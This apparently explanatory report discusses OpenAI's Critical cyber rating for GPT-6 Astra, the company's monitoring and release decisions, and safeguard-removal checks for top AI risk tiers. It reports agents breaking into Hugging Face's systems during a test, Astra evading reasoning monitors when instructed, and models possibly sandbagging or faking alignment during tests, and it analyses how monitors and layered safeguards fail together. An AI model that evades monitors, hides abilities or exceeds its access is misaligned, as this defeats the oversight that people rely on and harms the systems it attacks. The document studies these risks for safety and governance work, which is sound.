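GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first model that OpenAI placed in its top risk tier, Critical, for its cybersecurity capabilities. A model reaches this tier if, without human help, it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-protected systems. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal.

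OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on real software in which experts had the model attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours, but on a version that lacked some of the usual defences. It needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Its attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours. Astra also scored 100 per cent on a public test of attacks on known flaws, though OpenAI suspected that it remembered some of them from training.

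Outside results were more mixed. In tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. However, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target and that neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group.

In December the UK government's AI Security Institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), the models received only a goal and devised new techniques to reach it, which is close to the second of OpenAI's two criteria for a Critical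 rating.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Help Net Security notes that nobody was defending the network, one set of Windows protections was off, and the models ran without their usual safeguards. A setup error also gave them access to internal systems from the start. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes the institute as calling this "a position of assumed compromise". Whether these targets count as "hardened" is a matter of judgement. OpenAI took the cautious view, and the British results suggest it was right.

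### What the rating obliged OpenAI to do

OpenAI was already dealing with an accident when the first results came in. During a cybersecurity test, agents running on another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

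| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and paused internal work on it that did not meet new security controls |
| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned training run was still on hold, and that it would revise its framework |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had paused |
| 1 September | Confirmed the Critical rating |
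| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached its first conclusion the night before the announcement. OpenAI isolated Astra's test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring in which automated detectors look for signs of trouble inside the model and pass suspicious cases to more powerful systems, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the work. The monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed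 to run the monitored models.

For the release, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests, extended the monitoring to customers' use of the model as an agent, and at first limited its most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of these measures strengthen existing safeguards, but OpenAI also introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it, which is closer to a new kind of assessment.

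It is harder to say whether OpenAI did what its framework required. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards, but the framework's word is "halt". The halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard, which it writes itself. If the controls of 7 August amounted to such a standard, the duty to halt ended almost as soon as it began. If they did not, OpenAI should also have stopped work that met those controls, and it should not have restarted a large run four days before it confirmed the rating.

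Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still updating its framework on 18 August. Two weeks later, the company released Astra under the existing thresholds. Its internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient. Irregular and other outsiders had tested the model, but OpenAI did not need their approval to release it.

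The delay did happen, and OpenAI reports that it was costly. The evidence on the safeguards is mixed. In a test that gave models tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack 56 per cent of the time and Astra never did. But Astra is better at controlling what it reveals in its written reasoning, which the monitors read, and it sometimes evaded them when researchers told it to. A more capable model can therefore weaken monitoring, one of the safeguards that its rating calls for.

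### The proposals of November 2026

Under all these arrangements, the developer largely decides for itself whether its most dangerous models are safe enough. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed changing that in a November 2026 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". He opposes a general pause but called for a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing of the leading developers, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

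Most of this would change who assesses a model and who can stop it. The waiting period is a buffer measured in days, so nobody has to predict how fast a model's abilities will grow. It would give outside testers time they often lack. The UK institute's results on GPT-6 Astra appeared 89 days after OpenAI released it. Sixty to 90 days is still a guess, and testers would miss a problem that takes longer to find.

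David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies were seeking rules that suited them, Axios reported in December. A few weeks earlier, safety advocates had attacked Anthropic after Politico published a confidential bill that the company was circulating in Congress. They considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web. Anthropic's bill would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic agreed to rewrite that wording.

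## Should the highest AI risk tiers be assessed by a different method or with larger margins?

The building rules suggest an argument for changing the method at the highest AI risk tiers:

1. A safety margin covers uncertainty in a quantity that people know about and can measure.
2. The worst failures come from hazards that nobody listed, or from local failures that spread.
3. Larger margins therefore do little to prevent the worst failures, and the highest tier needs a check that works without naming the hazard.

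In the European rules, that check is the notional removal used for Class 2b, not the Class 3 risk assessment. The argument therefore supports keeping a removal check in the highest AI tier and adding a risk assessment to it.

### Does a margin cover the right quantity?

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) proposes a margin for AI based on those common in physical structures. It suggests that developers show a "margin of safety" between the current model and a plausible dangerous version. Where a large margin is impractical, it suggests more frequent inspections and extra controls.

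A model's measured ability depends on the test much more than a beam's measured strength does. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) discusses a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Models did up to 59 per cent better when testers raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), with no sign of a plateau. A model that seems safely below a threshold on one budget may cross it on a larger one.

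OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts in April 2026. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 56 per cent.

Developers can reduce these uncertainties by agreeing on a budget and running more tests, but a model's ability is only one part of the risk. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes capability scores as an input to a risk model, not its output, because the harm also depends on who uses the AI and what they attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out six steps for getting from abilities to harm. Its risk models combine how often people attempt something harmful, how likely they are to succeed, and how much harm a success causes. A margin on ability mainly affects the chance of success, so it can't make up for a bad estimate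 of the number of attackers.

### Do the worst AI failures come from unlisted hazards?

Using a different method for the highest tiers has less support for AI than for buildings, because there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. The top AI tiers also concern hazards that developers have already listed, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. If the worst AI disaster comes from one of these, targeted safeguards and larger margins could do much to prevent it.

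The list is still likely to be incomplete. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that nuclear and aerospace engineers can specify and bound the ways their systems fail, but that nobody can yet do this for general-purpose AI.

An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case shows how an assessment can miss a hazard. The company argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, because tests suggested that it lacked two abilities it would need, the stealth of the most skilled humans and enough awareness of its own situation.

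*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) cites two accidents in ordinary software. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a mistake in new code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, costing the firm over $460 million. In each case a single change passed the ordinary controls without any need for stealth and reached a system where it could do great damage.

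The reviewers also found gaps between DeepMind's risk categories. For example, the company assesses misuse and misalignment separately, but a person could misuse a misaligned model. Missing a risk in one of these gaps is like leaving a hazard out of the risk assessment for a Class 3 building.

### Removing a safeguard

The closest AI counterpart to notional removal is to assume that one safeguard has failed and ask how much harm could follow. A model with dangerous cyber abilities might have four safeguards: training to refuse harmful requests, monitoring of its actions, identity checks on users, and security against theft of its weights. The assessor would remove each in turn and test whether the others could contain the harm.

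The assessor doesn't need to know why a safeguard failed. Refusals might stop working because a user found a new trick, later training weakened them, or an employee switched them off. In each case, the monitors have to detect the harmful activity and somebody has to stop it in time.

Other industries already make similar checks. Touzet and colleagues describe a nuclear rule under which the operator assumes that a reactor loses its coolant and has the worst single safety-system failure at the same time. The emergency cooling must still prevent damage to the core. Likewise, an airliner must be able to climb after losing an engine at the most critical point of take-off, however unlikely that is.

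The UK AI Security Institute's tests without safeguards, described earlier, cover part of a removal check. They show what a model can do once its refusals are gone, but not whether a developer's monitors and staff would stop it. Mengesha argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' policies concentrate on prevention and neglect the ability to respond together when prevention fails. A removal check would expose this weakness, because a developer with no plan for stopping the harm would fail it.

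### When safeguards fail together

Suppose a model has three safeguards, any of which can stop an attack, and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000.

Now suppose that a shared cause defeats all three 5 per cent of the time. To keep each safeguard's total failure rate at one in ten, its chance of failing when the shared cause is absent must be about 5.3 per cent. The probability that all three fail is then:

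P = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.05

That is about 1 in 20, or 50 times the first result. Testing each safeguard alone would not reveal the difference, because each still fails one time in ten. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), on safety at the Large Hadron Collider, makes the same point about physical barriers, where even a fairly small shared cause can account for most of the probability that all of them fail.

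The table compares two ways of improving these safeguards.

| Case | All three safeguards present | One safeguard removed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 0.1% | 1% |
| Shared cause 5 per cent of the time | 5.0% | 5.3% |
| Same shared cause, but separate failures ten times rarer | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Shared cause ten times rarer, separate failures unchanged | 0.5% | 0.8% |

Greatly strengthening each safeguard against its own separate failures, which is a kind of larger margin, barely changes the total, whereas making the shared cause rarer cuts it almost tenfold.

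If a regulator allowed a failure rate of 2 per cent with one safeguard removed, the system with independent safeguards would pass and the one with the 5 per cent shared cause would fail. The assessor would find this difference only by attacking the two remaining safeguards together. Someone who tested them separately and multiplied the results would get 1 per cent for both systems and wrongly pass the one with the shared cause.

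Assessing the removal of one safeguard at a time isn't enough, because a single event can defeat several safeguards, just as an explosion can destroy several columns at once. The assessor should also look for such events. For example, someone who stole the model's weights could run it without monitoring or identity checks, and could retrain it to stop refusing.

Once the weights are stolen, the developer has almost no way to limit the harm, so the security of the weights is similar to a key element in a building. A larger margin is the right remedy here because the safeguard itself has to be much harder to defeat.

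### How often do AI safeguards share a cause?

Safeguards seem to fail together more often than separate tests suggest. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that 57 per cent of attacks got through six layers of safeguards, compared with the 47 per cent predicted from the layers' separate failures.

One likely reason is that developers build several safeguards from similar models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which the computer scientists Knight and Leveson had people independently write programs from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independent errors would explain, because people with similar training make similar mistakes. Other researchers repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, using 23 models, and again found many shared failures.

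The paper adds that models make more similar errors as they become more capable, and that a model used as a judge favours models that resemble it. A developer who uses one model to monitor another from the same family may therefore get less protection than from two separate safeguards, especially at the highest tiers.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven techniques for making models behave as intended with seven conditions that could defeat them. Three of the cheaper techniques are training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Five of the seven conditions could defeat all three, including a model learning early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.

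Other pairs of techniques have fewer failure conditions in common. In AI debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Only one of the seven conditions clearly makes both fail, which is that the model generalizes dangerously from its training to new situations.

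Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and whether debate works in practice is still an open question. They don't estimate how likely each condition is, so their comparison can't show whether the shared cause in the example should be set at 5 per cent or some other figure. But the comparison gives developers a reason to prefer a mediocre safeguard of a new type to another good one of a type they already use.

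### How much harm is too much?

AI has no agreed equivalent of the Class 2b limit of 15 per cent of a floor or 100 m². *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) calls the lack of widely accepted criteria for intolerable risk a persistent problem.

Developers mostly use ability thresholds, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Many also judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to a baseline, but they choose different baselines. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had to define severe harm themselves because the company had not said what scale of harm the case covered.

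Some industries have numerical risk limits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites an American limit of 1 in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

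Anterola and colleagues show how hard it is to calculate such a limit for AI. They ask how far a developer would have to restrict a model like Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to keep the extra yearly harm from cybercrime below $1 billion. Using an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, they calculate that the developer would have to hold exposure to about 1.5 per cent of what public access would create. But the cost of cybercrime could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and that range alone would move the limit from about 7.5 per cent to 0.75 per cent. Several other inputs are also their own assumptions, so they present the calculation as an illustration.

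A removal check is possible without a calculated limit. The 15 per cent floor-area limit for buildings has no known derivation either, but it gives every designer the same target. Deaths from a hypothetical cyberattack are harder to measure than floor area, so a regulator might do better to limit something testers can observe, such as how many harmful tasks a model completes before its monitors stop it.

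### Buildings obey known physics

Developers can't calculate what a model will do once a safeguard is removed, the way building designers can calculate how a structure will respond to losing a column. The forum post *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* makes the broader argument that nobody can say what a very capable AI should be doing in every situation, while a bridge designer knows exactly what a bridge is supposed to do.

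*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) raises a similar doubt about borrowing from nuclear power. Reactors follow a fairly small number of well-understood designs, while AI systems can fail in more varied ways, and it is harder to assess how likely their safeguards are to fail.

Engineers' knowledge of buildings is less settled than this comparison implies. Arup's *As structural engineers, safety must be our highest priority* warns that new construction methods are untested and that codes don't fully cover them, and cites Ronan Point as an example of the problems that can follow. Britain also introduced removal checks when it had very little data on explosions. Knowing little about how something will fail is a reason to use a check that doesn't depend on the cause.

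The objection does limit what a developer can learn from the check. A model that behaves safely in a thousand tests with one safeguard removed may still behave differently in a situation nobody tested, so the result is weaker evidence than a calculation based on the strength of steel.

### Buildings do not have to face an opponent

The European building rules don't cover terrorism or war, but many of the worst AI scenarios involve people deliberately misusing a model. Unlike a column in a building, a misaligned model might also look for ways around its safeguards and act when it would do the most harm.

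CEN narrows the exclusion in a note, adding that measures to limit the spread of damage may also provide adequate robustness against the excluded events.

The presence of attackers is also a reason to rely less on probabilities. A failure rate of one in ten means little if attackers can keep trying until they find a method that works, and then share it. The removal check avoids this problem for the safeguard it removes, because it assumes attackers have already defeated it.

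But a strategic model could undermine the check by behaving well during the test, or by deliberately performing badly so that testers underestimate it. Touzet and colleagues expect risk modelling to become less reliable if models routinely hide their abilities. Larger margins have the same weakness, since developers use test results to estimate how close a model is to the threshold. The highest tier therefore also needs evidence that doesn't come from the model's behaviour, such as limits on what the model can physically reach.

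### Who decides, and who can check?

A flexible assessment leaves more decisions to the developer, who has a strong reason to reach a favourable result. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that unless society has accepted limits on risk, developers can use safety-engineering language to give unverifiable claims a "veneer of safety". The review of DeepMind's case warns that developers who write their own safety cases are prone to confirmation bias.

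Koessler and colleagues add that a numerical limit gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates. They suggest that a company ask different experts about each step of a biological attack (planning the weapon, acquiring the materials, producing the agent, preparing it and releasing it) instead of asking each expert for the total risk. This makes it harder for any one person to manipulate the total. It doesn't remove honest disagreement, which was large even among the independent teams that assessed the ammonia plant.

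Margins seem much easier to verify than a safety case. Anterola and colleagues propose a simple minimum for cyber abilities, under which a model triggers stronger safeguards if it completes the 32-step attack even once in a fixed number of attempts on a fixed budget. An outside tester could repeat this test. The six people who reviewed DeepMind's safety case each spent about a day a week on it for three months, and did not have the company's hazard analyses.

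However, the simple test measures only the model's ability. To check whether restricted access makes the model safe enough, an auditor would need data on how often false identities pass the checks, how often users evade the monitors, and how well the company protects the weights. The auditor would need much of the same access to run a removal check. With that access, a removal check can be nearly as standard as an ability test, using the same attacks and the same budget with one named safeguard switched off.

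### Boundaries and gaming

Developers may also try to stay just below a tier. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) warns that fixed metrics encourage people to game the measurement and lose sight of its purpose. Changing the method at a tier boundary can strengthen the incentive to stay below it, because crossing it brings much more work, as adding a sixteenth storey to a block of flats does.

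The details of the test give developers plenty of ways to game it, such as limiting the number of attempts. Suppose a model can complete the simulated attack one time in 20. A developer who stops after ten attempts has a 60 per cent chance of missing this ability, but with 100 attempts the chance falls to about 0.6 per cent. Anterola and colleagues therefore want the number of attempts fixed in advance.

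Using the same method in every tier, with larger margins in the higher ones, would reduce a developer's incentive to seek a lower rating but not eliminate it, because the requirements would still rise at each tier boundary. A regulator could get some of the same benefit by requiring developers in the second-highest tier to do a basic check of what happens when a safeguard is removed, and those in the highest tier to do a harder version.

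### Fixed minimum rules plus a study of the particular system

Research on AI risk seldom draws on structural codes. Touzet and colleagues compare nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. Koessler and colleagues review limits in aviation, nuclear power, aerospace, shipping and hazardous materials. Jackson and colleagues trace AI risk modelling to five research traditions, none of which concerns building robustness. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that work on domestic AI safety rules often draws on nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and finance. The "margin of safety" proposal borrowed the safety factor from structural engineering, but not the rules against disproportionate collapse.

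These other industries nevertheless lead to a similar answer. Touzet and colleagues found that all five combine fixed pass-or-fail checks with estimates of probability, and argue that AI should too. The nuclear industry began with fixed checks on a set list of severe accidents. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island involved a chain of equipment failures and human errors that were hard to predict with such checks. The industry then made much more use of probabilities, but kept the fixed checks as a minimum.

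The US Navy relies more heavily on fixed requirements for its submarines. To certify a submarine, its SUBSAFE programme requires engineers to provide observations, measurements or test results. It does not accept estimated probabilities as evidence for certification, because nobody can verify them. Engineers use probabilities mainly to study new technology for which there is no earlier evidence, such as lithium-ion batteries.

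Several AI proposals take this middle position. Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform decisions and help set capability thresholds, but not to determine either while the estimates are so unreliable. Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds, with each company still assessing its own models before release.

So far their minimum is least useful for the highest tiers. They could not derive a common threshold for OpenAI's Critical tier in cybersecurity because Anthropic and Google DeepMind have no equivalent. In biology they found too little evidence to set any number. For automated AI research they do propose a threshold, based on how fast AI is improving. Their lowest cybersecurity threshold is already out of date as a warning, since GPT-6.2 Astra has taken over a much harder test network in every run.

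The case-specific part could be a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends safety cases to both companies and regulators, but some supporters of careful assessment have criticisms. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds significant limitations in how AI researchers have adapted safety cases from older industries. Touzet and colleagues object that a safety case does not try to cover every route to harm or estimate how likely each one is. They want developers to model the risks first and use the results as evidence in the safety case.

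A combined rule for the highest tier might require a standard test of the model's abilities, a removal check for each safeguard and each group of safeguards that could fail together, and then a study of the particular system. As in the American building rules, the study could justify more protection than the minimum but not less. Developers would still use larger margins for abilities they can measure and for any safeguard whose loss they could not contain.

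Touzet and colleagues go further, arguing that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, and that developers should have to prove they can't happen. They accept that nobody can yet prove this for current models, and call for research into designs that would make such a proof possible. CEN's 2006 standard, by contrast, describes zero risk as impracticable and allows some risk to remain.

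A removal check gives much less assurance than a proof, but developers could start using it with existing models. Deciding what should happen when a model fails the check is harder. A building's designer can add a column or strengthen a beam and know roughly how much that will help. An AI developer may have no remedy that works, so the rule would have to state whether the company may continue to use or develop the model while it looks for one.
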